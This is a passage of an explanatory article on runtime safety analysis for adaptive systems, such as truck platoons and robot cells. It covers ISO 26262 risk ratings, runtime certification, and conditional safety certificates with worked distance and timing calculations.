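# Runtime safety analysis in adaptive systems, and how learned components fit into it

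## Why some safety analysis must happen while a system runs

Runtime safety analysis is safety engineering that a system performs during its own operation. Conventionally, engineers finish the analysis before delivery. They study a design, work out how it could injure someone, add protections, and write down why the result is safe enough. This suits a machine that never changes after it leaves the factory. But an adaptive system alters its own structure or behaviour as it runs, in response to its state, its surroundings or its goals, so it may differ from the system the engineers studied. With runtime safety analysis, engineers still do most of the work in advance, but they leave some questions for the system to settle using facts it can gather only in operation.

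### The platoon as an adaptive system

Much of the research uses the same example, a platoon, which is a column of vehicles in which a leader sets the pace and the others follow automatically at short distance. The most detailed public account comes from ENSEMBLE, a European project that put trucks of up to seven brands into platoons on real roads. ENSEMBLE's *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (2022) distinguishes the leading, following and trailing trucks, and requires every truck to be able to take any of these places. The trucks exchange radio messages with fields for acceleration, weight, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the truck's position in the platoon, according to ENSEMBLE's *Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy* (2022). Trucks join and leave while driving, and sometimes a car cuts in between two of them.

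Engineers express the distance between vehicles as a time gap, the number of seconds the follower needs to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), a gap of 1.5 s is 37.5 m and a gap of 0.3 s is 7.5 m. ENSEMBLE specified two kinds of platooning. In the Platooning Support Function, every truck has a driver who remains responsible, and the gap is about 1.5 s. In the Platooning Autonomous Function, which the project did not build, only the leading truck needs a driver and the gap can shrink to 0.3 s.

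An adaptive system consists of a managed system, which delivers the service, and a controller, which changes the managed system when conditions change (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015, *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*). In a following truck, the managed system is whatever is currently regulating speed and distance. In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, by Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, the truck has two modes. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, it uses data from the other vehicles. In plain adaptive cruise control, it relies on its own sensors. Each mode is an ordinary fixed program, and the adaptation is the switch between them.

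The usual description of how the controller works is the MAPE-K loop, which Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess introduced in 2003 in a manifesto on self-managing computers. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Suppose that the radio link between a follower and its leader begins to drop messages:

- Monitor: the controller collects the measured distance, the truck's own speed and the age of the last message.
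- Analyse: it checks these against what the truck must satisfy. Kabir and colleagues use two conditions, *d* ≥ *d*ₛ (the distance is at least the minimum safe distance) and a speed no higher than the legal limit. If *d*ₛ depends on data from the leader, the controller can no longer verify the first condition.
- Plan: it picks a response, here a longer gap and plain adaptive cruise control until verification is possible again.
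- Execute: it slows the truck to open the gap and changes mode.
- Knowledge: all four steps draw on shared data, such as the speed limit, the rules for switching and a description of the truck.

Then the loop starts over. During the change, the truck spends a few seconds without fresh data before it has lengthened its gap. This is why Cheng and colleagues want the required properties to hold before, during and after an adaptation.

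The term "self-adaptive" is widely used but has no agreed definition. In *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*, Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025) collected 1,493 papers, judged 314 relevant, and found only nine that set out to define such systems formally. None of the nine definitions has been widely adopted. They argue that the MAPE-K loop does not provide a definition either, because it describes any self-managing system equally well. This disagreement matters less for safety than it might, since the practical question is whether a given change can invalidate the safety analysis, whatever the change is called.

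A mixed-brand platoon is also open, meaning that its members connect during operation to systems their designers may not have known about. Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, calls these open adaptive systems and points out the problem that their members connect as equals and none has a description of the whole.

### How engineers argue that a system is safe

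The conventional procedure begins by identifying hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to harm. Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022) carried out this procedure for both ENSEMBLE functions in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, so one hazard from their analysis can illustrate every step. They found hazards by applying guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "unintended" and "late" to each function of the platoon. For example, applying "no" to braking identifies the hazard that a following truck fails to slow down.

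The next step is to rate the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses classes for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the driving situation (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), meaning how well the people involved could still avoid harm. For the truck that fails to brake on a dry highway at 80 to 90 km/h, Pezzano and colleagues chose the top class on all three scales. A collision could kill (S3), trucks spend more than a tenth of their operating time in these driving conditions (E4), and the following truck has no driver to correct the fault (C3).

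A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. If none of the classes is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. The braking failure scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is rated ASIL D. The level sets how rigorously engineers must design and check a function. It does not predict how often the function will fail, and the failure rate is not used in the rating.

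The safety goal that follows from this rating is to avoid a collision caused by the following truck's loss of deceleration, and it inherits the rating's level, ASIL D. Pezzano and colleagues derived requirements from this goal. The following truck must brake automatically to keep a safe distance from the truck ahead and from anything that enters the gap between them. If braking fails, the only acceptable outcome is to restore it, which may require a second braking system.

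The engineers must also find out what could cause the failure. Trapp describes two directions of search, and most standards require both. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from a hazard and draw a logical diagram of the combinations of faults that cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from a single part, work out how it can fail, and follow the effects forwards. Finally, they put everything into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

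This procedure works well for its purpose. For the Autonomous Function, Pezzano and colleagues examined 208 combinations of malfunction and driving situation and derived 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D. For the Support Function, they examined 43 combinations and found nothing above ASIL B. ENSEMBLE's first plan had combined a responsible driver with gaps of 0.8 s. An earlier analysis rated that combination ASIL D because a driver who serves as the backup needs time to react, so the partners dropped the plan and replaced their original three platooning levels with the two functions.

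### What adaptation breaks

All of this work assumes, usually implicitly, that the system is running in the configuration that the engineers analysed. Trapp observes that existing methods assume the system is completely specified and its behaviour predictable before the assessment begins. Kabir and colleagues add that ISO 26262 and the more general standard IEC 61508 provide for safety analysis only during design. On Trapp's reading, IEC 61508 also rules out dynamic reconfiguration.

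The safe gap between two trucks in a platoon depends on how hard each can brake. For the Support Function, Pezzano and colleagues assume that every truck can brake at 5 m/s² or better, the legal minimum in a roadworthiness test, and they treat 8 m/s² as full braking. A truck at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. From 25 m/s, that distance is 62.5 m at the lower rate and about 39 m at the higher. If the weaker truck is behind the stronger one, it needs some 23 m more to stop, even if both start braking at the same instant. A gap of 0.3 s is only 7.5 m at that speed, so the trucks would collide. This problem does not arise if the weaker truck is in front.

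So the same two trucks, each with a sound safety case, are safe in one order and dangerous in the other. Seven trucks can line up in 5,040 orders, even without counting differences in load, tyre wear, road wetness or software version. ENSEMBLE lists estimating braking performance among its key unsolved challenges. Each truck needs to know how well it and the truck ahead can brake at that moment. This is runtime evidence, which the safety argument needs but engineers can collect only after delivery, while the trucks are operating.

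Trapp compares these events with steps in a development project. A truck joining a platoon is like engineers integrating components, and a truck changing its own behaviour is like engineers modifying a design. In a project, either step would trigger tests, an analysis of the consequences and often a fresh assessment. On the highway, both happen within seconds and without an engineer. Trapp therefore accepts a solution only if it makes integration in operation as safe as integration during development, and adaptation as safe as a modification by the developers.

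Designing for the worst case can avoid the problem. The Support Function largely does this by keeping a long gap and relying on the driver to step in when its limited braking is too weak. But this approach gives up most of what makes platooning attractive, since ENSEMBLE expects the gains in efficiency and road capacity to come from shorter gaps. The need for runtime analysis therefore depends on the margins a designer will accept. Designers who accept wide margins can often do without it, but it is probably necessary for a gap of 0.3 s among trucks from manufacturers who never compared designs.

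### Moving part of the argument into operation

In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argued that if adaptation moves to runtime, some of the assurance and verification should move there too. He developed this early and influential proposal in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) and, in *Runtime Certification* (2008), set out how a safety case could support it.

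Rushby writes the elements of a safety case as theorems of the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

which reads: under the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, the design *S* provably meets the requirement *R*. For a following truck, *R* might be that it never hits the truck ahead, and one of the assumptions might be that the truck ahead cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². Once the assumptions stand in the open like this, software can check some of them in operation. A monitor, a component that watches another and signals when its output should not be trusted, can raise an alarm when an assumption fails. Rushby would also monitor for departures from the behaviour that engineers saw in testing, and for violations of the top-level safety claims themselves.

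Rushby's evidence comes from aircraft incidents. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because software in a motion-sensing unit had restarted on the assumption that at most one accelerometer was faulty, when two were. In the same year, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying to London ran out of fuel, although other tanks held plenty, because the computer controlling the pumps could no longer send commands. A simple check that the pumps ran at least once an hour could have caught the A340 fault. Rushby concedes that directly monitoring the assumption about accelerometers would not have been feasible on the 777, because a system cannot always tell which of its parts are faulty.

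A third incident is evidence against hasty automatic responses. In 1997 the displays of an American Airlines A300 went blank while the pilots were fighting to regain control, because built-in software mistook the aircraft's real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second for a sensor error and reset the system. These cases make it credible that violated assumptions are a main source of failure in certified software. They do not test Rushby's remedy, which the paper outlines without an experiment. He presents it as a supplement to analysis before deployment.

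Software engineers had meanwhile developed a tool that fits the proposal, the model at runtime. This is a model of a system that the system itself updates and evaluates while it operates. For a platoon, it could hold the order of the trucks, their current braking ability and the mode each is in. Cheng and colleagues stress that the model and the system are causally connected, so that a change in the platoon updates the model and a change in the model can reconfigure the platoon. They also argue that an analysis has far fewer possibilities to cover in operation, because many quantities that are not yet fixed during development have definite values by then. The truck has to analyze only the order it is driving in and can ignore the other 5,039 possible orders.

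Trapp applied this idea to safety. A system that can carry a model of its structure can also carry a fault tree or a safety certificate, provided engineers put it into a form that a computer can evaluate quickly and add rules for what to do with each result. He would move as little of the safety analysis as possible into operation. No expert is present at runtime to make the final check, so certification bodies and the public have to trust the machine with every task that moves, and choosing those tasks becomes a design decision of its own.

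Rushby and his successors differ over how well the method can handle the unexpected. Rushby wanted it to protect against circumstances nobody had anticipated, such as major structural damage to an aircraft. Kabir and colleagues assume that designers can foresee every state the system may enter, and that the only unknown is which state it is in at any moment. This assumption makes the problem much easier, and much of the progress depends on it.

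Learned components add a second difficulty, which remains even when the system has a perfect model of its own configuration. Engineers produce a learned component's behaviour by training it on data instead of writing it from a specification. One example is a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images, so that a following truck can detect a car cutting in. The runtime model may correctly record that there are five trucks with known brakes and fresh messages, operating in a mode that engineers analysed in full, and the network may still miss a pale trailer against a bright sky. No document lists the images on which it will fail, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. When it does fail, the hardware is sound and the program is running as its developers installed it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) addresses this case,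 in which a platoon's runtime safety model has to allow for the errors of a component that is working normally.

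## Choosing which safety tasks to move into operation

Conventional safety work goes from hazard analysis through testing and the safety case to a certificate. In *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, Trapp and Schneider (2014) proposed that the system take over these tasks during operation, starting with the last and working backwards. They distinguish four levels. At each level, the system keeps the tasks it already has and adds an earlier one that engineers used to do.

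### The four levels

The smallest step moves only the final check into operation. During development, engineers prepare a certificate for each vehicle and an assessor approves it. The certificate lists what the vehicle guarantees and what it requires from others. Suppose a truck wants to join the end of a platoon at a gap of 0.3 s. Its certificate might guarantee a safe distance at that gap on condition that the truck ahead reliably reports its braking ability. The joining truck checks this condition against the certificate of the truck ahead. If the condition isn't met, it can fall back on a weaker guarantee, such as a safe distance at 1.5 s. It doesn't have to work out why a guarantee holds. Even when certificates match, safe components can form an unsafe whole, so Trapp and Schneider expect that the combination will often need extra checks.

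With a runtime safety case, the truck also carries the argument behind the certificate, along with the evidence and the conditions under which each piece is valid. If the evidence for the truck's braking ability comes from tests on a dry road, rain invalidates it. The system can then look for an argument that does not need this evidence, perhaps one that supports a weaker guarantee. It can also repeat a check that engineers defined in advance, such as briefly applying the brakes before the truck closes up, and use the new result. If neither works, it has to withdraw the guarantee.

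Sometimes no existing check applies, for example if the joining truck has new distance-control software that nobody has tested behind the software of the truck ahead. The two programs might amplify each other's corrections. At the level of runtime verification, the system would have to devise tests for this pairing, decide what counts as a pass and run them. Ideally it would also locate and isolate the fault behind a failed test, which developers already find difficult during development.

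Runtime hazard analysis returns to the start of the sequence, where the safety goals themselves can change. For example, a city bus with standing passengers might request to join the truck platoon. Hard braking prevents collisions between the trucks, but on the bus it can throw people to the floor. If the engineers considered only trucks, none of their safety goals covers this hazard. The system would have to recognise it, rate its risk and set a new goal, then build the argument and evidence from scratch.

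### Flexibility against acceptance

Moving more of the sequence into operation lets a system cope with less predictable changes. Trapp and Schneider separate situations that the designers anticipated from those they did not. In an anticipated situation, such as a wet road or a lost radio message, the designers knew that something would vary and left its value open. Certificates can handle these situations if engineers can list the variants. If there are too many to list, a runtime safety case may be more practical.

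Certificates alone cannot handle an unanticipated situation, because only the underlying safety case can show whether their guarantees still hold. If only the design has to change, a runtime safety case may be enough, though the system may also need to create new tests. If the safety goals change too, the system needs all four levels.

Moving safety tasks into operation reduces acceptance, the probability that safety authorities and legislators will approve the system. Trapp and Schneider give certificates the best chance and call acceptance of runtime hazard analysis "quite improbable". They had no practical experience to draw on and describe the ranking as a qualitative estimate. It assumes that authorities will be more reluctant the more responsibility a system has and the more complex it is. Both assumptions are plausible, but Trapp and Schneider cite no actual decision by an assessor,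 and the ranking favours conditional safety certificates, an approach they helped to develop.

The number of levels may also matter less than who writes the rules. Trapp and Schneider think authorities would probably accept tests in operation if engineers had defined them beforehand, because built-in self-tests are already familiar. Trapp returned to this point in *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), an article from the German Fraunhofer research institute he directs. One of his examples is a driverless shuttle that, when moving faster than 5 km/h, stops whenever a pedestrian comes too close. In a crowd, this rule would keep it from setting off again, so from a standstill it follows a different safety concept, edging into gaps while it checks that people are paying attention and moving aside.

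The shuttle changes its safety requirements during operation, but engineers wrote both sets and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Trapp knows of no approach that leaves this judgement to the system, and he considers that a good thing.

A vehicle does not need the same level throughout. Trapp and Schneider would reserve the complex levels for modules that have to adapt flexibly, and keep those modules small. Each module would still provide a certificate to its neighbours, whichever level it uses internally. In a truck, the brakes might need only a certificate, while a distance controller that adapts to many combinations of load and weather might need a safety case. Certificates are probably also enough for connecting trucks to each other. But two programs on the same computer compete for its processor and memory, so combining them safely may also require a runtime safety case.

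### Two ways to avoid runtime analysis

Designers have two simpler options, and both deserve a serious look before anyone builds safety models into a vehicle.

One option is to analyse every configuration before delivery. Human experts then make all the judgements, and the vehicle carries no additional safety software that could be wrong. To a safety engineer, adaptation is just more behaviour to analyse. Trapp and Schneider note that ISO 26262 already explains how to deal with large sets of configurations.

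Diemert and Weber (2022) argue in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that an infinite number of configurations need not be an obstacle if engineers can show that all of them are safe. Their example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller. The hazard is that water leaves the heater at more than 90 °C for longer than 2 s. If engineers show that each of ten controller settings prevents this under all operating conditions, the heater can switch among them freely. A learned component could choose the setting, since a poor choice would reduce performance without making the heater unsafe.

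This option fails when there are too many configurations or when they are unknown. Seven trucks in any order, with two control modes for each of the six followers, make 322,560 combinations, and no list can include a truck model that goes on sale next year. Engineers could still write one proof that covers the worst pairing of brakes, but that would rule out the 0.3 s gap. Trapp and Schneider conclude that analysis during development is sufficient only for closed systems, where the designers know all the possible members.

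A running system has fewer open possibilities to analyse, as Cheng and colleagues point out, but there can still be too many to check. Habermaier, Eberhardinger and colleagues studied systems that organise themselves into configurations nobody knows in advance. They report that model checking, an exhaustive search through the states a system can reach, is often too slow at runtime. They reduce what has to be checked by analysing the self-organising parts separately from the rest.

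The other option is to watch only the outputs and intervene when they become dangerous. In the water heater, an independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 s if the outgoing water exceeds 90 °C. Engineers then have to show that the monitor works and that the adaptive controller cannot interfere with it, but they need not show that the controller's choices are safe. The monitor protects against errors nobody predicted, including those of a learned controller. Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend this approach for a real heater. Trapp and Schneider agree that a monitor that caught and handled every dangerous failure would make further assurance of the module unnecessary, but they consider the effectiveness of such monitors very limited in practice.

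The heater is an easy case because switching it off makes it safe. A truck driving 7.5 m behind another at 25 m/s can't reach a safe state as quickly. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the truck ahead, it needs 15 s to widen the gap to 37.5 m, and the truck ahead may brake hard in the meantime.

Choosing the monitor's threshold is also difficult. In his article for Fraunhofer, Trapp criticises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for checking whether an automated vehicle is keeping a safe distance. The formulas include a maximum deceleration, which should differ between a dry road, heavy rain and snow. With one fixed value, the monitor is too strict in some conditions or too lenient in others. A monitor that adjusts the value needs runtime evidence about the road and gives engineers another adaptive component to analyse.

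### A decision procedure

Designers can narrow the choice by asking three questions about each module:

1. Do engineers know all the configurations? If they can show that every one is safe in all operating conditions, the analysis can stay in development. If some are safe only under certain conditions, the system must check those conditions in operation, and certificates are the natural tool. If the configurations are unknown because other manufacturers supply the partners, each manufacturer can certify its own part and leave the match to runtime. A system that generates new configurations for itself needs at least a runtime safety case with fresh evidence for each one.
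2. Do the safety goals stay fixed? If so, people can keep the hazard analysis. If not, the designer should prevent the change or refer it to engineers, because no established method lets a system redo this analysis acceptably.
3. Does a safe state exist, and can the system always reach it in time? If so, an independent monitor may replace much of the analysis. If not, the system has to establish that a change is safe before making it.

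Diemert and Weber's heater illustrates two answers to the first question. One aggressive controller setting is safe only when the incoming water is fast-flowing and colder than 2 °C, so the heater must monitor the water for an extended period to confirm both conditions before using it. In another version, the heater changes the weights of a neural network that controls the heating. Engineers cannot examine every possible network, so the heater runs each candidate through a suite of simulations and rejects any that fails. It then tracks how long the water stays within 5% of the temperature limit, and resets the controller if this happens too often. The simulations may still miss a dangerous case. Diemert and Weber acknowledge that one simple example is not enough to validate their classification.

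When a truck follows another in a platoon at a 0.3 s gap, engineers know the truck's own modes but not all its possible partners. If the platoon admits only trucks, the goals stay fixed. The truck cannot reach a safe state quickly. These conditions favor certificates, supported by runtime evidence about braking. The choice also depends on whether the truck can refuse a change. It can reject a partner with an unsuitable certificate, but it cannot stop a car from cutting in or a radio from failing. Engineers have to prepare a safe response to each such event in advance, because the truck has no time to search for one.

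Trapp and Schneider similarly conclude that industry most urgently needs systems that connect freely but adapt only to anticipated situations. Engineers would analyse each system during development and leave the remaining conditions to certificates.

*Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees* (Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) divides the work in a comparable way. Engineers assess a model of the possible adaptations in advance. In operation, the system uses observations of its own state and surroundings to determine which adaptations are currently safe, and the planner can choose freely among those. Kreutz and colleagues tried this in a case study with a mobile robot, but they still describe safety verification for self-adaptive systems as an "unresolved research challenge".

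### How much of the research addresses safety

Systematic reviews suggest that only a small part of the research on adaptive systems deals with physical safety. *A Survey of Formal Methods in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2012) covers work published in 16 conferences, workshops and journals from 2000 to 2011. Of 6,353 studies, it includes 75 that used formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for describing a system and reasoning about its behaviour. A third of the 75 used these methods at runtime, and only 23 used them to provide evidence that the system had the desired properties.

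About 19% of the studies verified a "safety" property, which in formal methods means any statement that something bad never happens. The bad event could be a web shop charging a customer twice. When Weyns and colleagues classified the concerns behind the studies, the most common were performance (32%) and reliability (27%), and no category covered harm to people.

A later review, *A systematic review on security and safety of self-adaptive systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2023), looked directly at hazards and security attacks. It found 1,430 papers in four databases and 1,402 more by following citations, and selected 21. These cover security as well as safety, so at most 21 are on safety alone. *Models@run.time*, a general review of models at runtime by Bencomo, Götz and Song, included 271 papers. The two reviews had different selection criteria, so the comparison is only rough.

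Pekaric and colleagues also found that the analyses often leave out the adaptation process, such as a truck's change of mode. Researchers mostly tested their proposals in simulation, often with simple scenarios, and did not model safety and security together. The two are hard to separate in a platoon, because an attacker who blocks the radio creates the same hazard as a broken transmitter.

More recent work fills some of these gaps. *Bridging safety and security in complex systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) combines fault trees with diagrams of possible attacks and evaluates both within the MAPE-K loop of a quadcopter drone. The loop's planning step then uses the calculated risks to choose adaptations. A newer mapping study, *Software architecture based self adaptation in robotics* (2025), covers 37 studies, but it surveys the approaches' general characteristics and how researchers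 evaluate them, so it does not update the figures on safety.

The research is also uneven across the four levels. For certificates, Trapp and Schneider could already cite industrial applications of the conditional safety certificate in 2014. They also found several methods for running predefined checks in operation, which could supply evidence for a runtime safety case, but none for creating new verification models or for full runtime hazard analysis. Researchers have since built systems that modify their safety cases in operation, but *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) observes that these generally have only weak links to the verification results from development.

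## Checking safety certificates when systems connect

The conditional safety certificate (ConSert) implements the first of Trapp and Schneider's four levels, leaving only the final check to the running system. Daniel Schneider developed the method in his doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014). When systems connect, they evaluate the conditions in their certificates themselves, and the result serves as a safety certificate for the combined system.

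### What a certificate contains

The certificate of a following truck could have these parts:

- A guarantee is a safety property that the system offers, such as keeping a safe distance at a short gap.
- A demand is a property that it needs from another system, such as a speed report from the leader that is at most 2 km/h too high.
- Runtime evidence is a fact that the system establishes in operation, such as a radio delay of less than 300 ms.
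- A tree of AND and OR gates connects the demands and the evidence to the guarantee.

A small tree appears in Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a 2022 introduction to the method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering. It belongs to a laser scanner near a robot, and the guarantee *G* is that the robot's wider surroundings are free of people:

*G* = (*E*₁ OR *E*₂) AND *E*₃

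Here *E*₁ means that the far zone is empty, *E*₂ that any detected object is approaching at no more than 2 m/s, and *E*₃ that a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. If something enters the zone slowly, *E*₁ becomes false, but the guarantee remains valid because *E*₂ is true. Without the engineer's approval, the guarantee is invalid whatever the scanner measures. If the speed value is missing, the software treats *E*₂ as false. Because the trees have no NOT gate, losing a sensor can make a valid guarantee invalid, but never an invalid one valid.

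### From safety case to certificate

Engineers derive the tree from a safety case. They begin with the usual hazard analysis and write one safety case for each type of system. As they break a claim into smaller ones, they eventually reach one that holds only if another manufacturer's system provides a particular service with particular properties. The safety case stops there, and the rest of the argument has to come from the other manufacturer's safety case.

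Fraunhofer IESE then converts the safety case piece by piece. The top goal becomes a guarantee, and each condition about what another system provides becomes a demand. Other facts that engineers can establish only in operation become runtime evidence, including those that a person checks by hand. AND gates in the tree join claims that are all needed, and OR gates join claims when any one is enough. The tree can omit tests that engineers completed during development, such as a brake test.

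The tree keeps the logic of the safety case without its reasons. This makes it quick to evaluate, but a mistake in the original argument carries over into the tree, and checks during operation will not reveal it. The method therefore still depends on a strict manual review before anyone issues the certificate.

### Compatible in principle, and safe at the moment

The systems use their certificates in two ways. At composition time, when someone connects or rearranges the systems, software checks whether they could cooperate safely in principle. At evaluation time, which lasts as long as the systems work together, monitors check whether the guarantees hold at that moment.

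To compose systems, Fraunhofer IESE's software starts with those that demand nothing from others, such as sensors, and adds the rest one at a time. It rejects a system if any of its demands has no matching guarantee among the systems already present. The user has to choose the order. Two systems with demands on each other could not join, because neither could be added first.

A guarantee and a demand match only if they concern the same type of service and the same kind of quantity. For numbers, the software also compares the ranges, and which range must lie inside the other depends on what the demand limits. If the follower accepts a speed error of 0 to 4 km/h, a leader that guarantees 0 to 2 km/h is good enough, because the guaranteed range lies inside the demanded one. If a robot needs up to 0.6 s to stop, a scanner that guarantees up to 0.7 s of warning is good enough, because the demanded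 range lies inside the guaranteed one.

Once the systems are running, each monitor collects its own evidence and the guarantees from its partners, evaluates its trees, and sends out the guarantees that currently hold. Sensors sometimes give a single wrong reading, so the monitor keeps the last few readings and uses the majority value. With a window of three, one false reading between two true ones does not change the value the monitor uses.

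This filter also delays the detection of a real loss, which needs two readings to reach a majority. A monitor that takes ten readings a second could therefore keep a guarantee for up to 0.2 s after it has stopped being true. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 320 mm in that time, so engineers have to include the delay in their safety margins.

### A robot, a scanner and a person

Fraunhofer IESE's main example is a robot arm that picks material out of boxes on a workbench while a person delivers and collects the boxes. The arm could hit the person, but a complete fence would make the shared work impossible, so a laser scanner monitors the floor around the bench. The scanner passes a guarantee to the workspace, which passes one to the arm, which passes one to the picking application.

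The guarantee that travels up this chain is a length of time: how long a person at the edge of the scanned zone would need, at least, to reach the arm's working area. Part of that time is already gone before the scanner reports anything. Its response time is

*t*₀ = (*t*ₛ + *t*ᵢ) · *n* + *t*ₚ

where *t*ₛ is the duration of one scan, *t*ᵢ is extra time for protection against interference, *n* is the number of scans that the scanner evaluates before it reports, and *t*ₚ is the time for processing the signal. With illustrative values of 30 ms, 0 ms, 2 and 35 ms, the response time is 95 ms.

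The calculation assumes a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, so the person covers 152 mm during the response time. Engineers add allowances for the scanner's measuring tolerance (here 100 mm) and for reflections (here none). They also allow for an arm reaching in above the scanner's beam. This last allowance is 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the scanner's mounting height, which makes 1,080 mm for a scanner at 300 mm. Altogether, the scanner uses up

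152 + 100 + 0 + 1,080 = 1,332 mm

A zone of exactly this size would guarantee 0 s. A zone of 2,500 mm leaves 1,168 mm, which takes about 0.73 s to cross at walking speed.

The workspace subtracts the network delay, say 0.05 s, and offers the arm 0.68 s, but only if a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. Suppose the arm needs up to 0.6 s to stop from full speed and 0.25 s from a reduced speed. The demand for 0.6 s is within the offer, so the systems are compatible and the arm can work at full speed as long as the zone stays empty.

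When the person steps into the zone, the evidence that it is empty becomes false and the arm's full-speed demand is no longer met. If the scanner also monitors a smaller zone of 2,000 mm, that zone still supports a guarantee of 0.37 s after the network delay. This is enough for the reduced speed, so the arm slows down and the application continues with a lower output. If the person also enters the smaller zone, the arm must stop.

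The demand can also go unmet before the robot starts. If a technician sets the scanner to evaluate 16 scans instead of two, its response time rises to 515 ms and the scanner uses up 2,004 mm, so the large zone offers only 0.26 s after the network delay. The software then finds no match for full speed at composition time, even though nobody is near the robot and every device is working.

All these figures depend on the assumed walking speed. If someone ran at 3 m/s, the large zone would allow about 0.35 s instead of 0.73 s, and Fraunhofer IESE lists a fast approach among the remaining risks. Engineers could turn this assumption into runtime evidence, as the small tree already does with its 2 m/s limit. Fraunhofer IESE presents its hazard analysis as an example that may be incomplete or wrong, so the case shows how the calculation works but does not establish that the robot cell is safe.

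### A common format for safety information

Certificates from different manufacturers can match only if they use the same format. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; originally 2015) proposed the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) for this purpose, a machine-readable file that accompanies a component throughout its life. The file holds the component's safety requirements, the arguments that it meets them, and the supporting evidence, such as fault trees. It also describes how faults pass through the component to others.

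The format is useful during development too. A carmaker may have to assess more than a thousand variants of a powertrain controller in a year, and its suppliers may all use different analysis tools. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues wanted each supplier to keep its own tools and convert the results into a common structure, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel. The converted files can omit trade secrets. The integrator could then combine the files and see which analyses a change affects. For systems already in use, a central registry would let a manufacturer check a new product against existing ones, and vehicles that connect on the move would evaluate the files on board.

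In this scheme, a ConSert is a first, partial DDI for use in operation. *DEIS* (2021), from the European project that developed the format, allows much richer contents, including fault trees and Bayesian networks that a system can evaluate while it runs. A successor project, SESAME, extended the idea to teams of robots. SESAME's executable DDIs contain hazards, their causes and effects, and possible corrective actions, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. But in 2022, seven years after the first proposal, Fraunhofer IESE still described the integration of ConSerts into the format as unfinished.

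### Certificates for a two-truck platoon

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, went through the whole derivation for two trucks. A person drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed and distance. The hazard is a distance shorter than the safe distance *d*ₛ, which they take from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

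*d*ₛ = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*

or zero if the result is negative. The follower drives at speed *v* and needs the time *ρ* to react. In the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at only *b*. These terms add up to the follower's stopping distance. The last term is the stopping distance of the leader, which drives at *u* and brakes at up to *c*.

For each quantity, engineers can either assume the worst case permanently or monitor the actual value. Reich and colleagues monitor both speeds and the radio delay, which is part of the reaction time. This gives the trucks the following certificates:

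| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed measurement AND engine-based estimate both work |
| Leader | Reported speed at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based estimate works |
| Follower | Safe platooning at a small distance | Leader's error at most 2 km/h AND radio delay below 300 ms AND own speed measurement works |
| Follower | Safe platooning at a medium distance | Leader's error at most 4 km/h AND the same two pieces of evidence |

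Suppose the leader's stability control system fails and the wheel-speed measurement is lost too. The leader withdraws its 2 km/h guarantee but can still offer 4 km/h. The follower can no longer support the small distance, so it drops back to the medium one. If the leader also loses the engine-based estimate, neither guarantee remains and platooning has to end. These intermediate levels matter because the function cannot simply be switched off on a highway, as Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser point out in *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*.

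The formula gives the extra distance the follower needs when the measurement is lost. If the leader reports 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², an error of 2 km/h means it could stop about 1.7 m sooner than the follower expects. An error of 4 km/h doubles this to 3.4 m, so the follower has to add another 1.7 m to its distance. This is a modest adjustment compared with leaving the platoon.

The limit on the radio delay has a larger effect. A delay of 300 ms would use up a 0.3 s gap, so these certificates could not support such a gap if the delay came close to its limit. Reich and colleagues also keep fixed worst-case values for acceleration and braking, so Trapp's objection to a fixed braking value still applies. Engineers could add monitored braking values in the same way if the trucks can estimate them reliably.

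The distance between the trucks depends on both of them, so neither can guarantee it alone. Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for it, because only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state after the radio link fails. The leader supplies its own speed, which it can measure better than the follower can.

### Contracts that calculate with numbers

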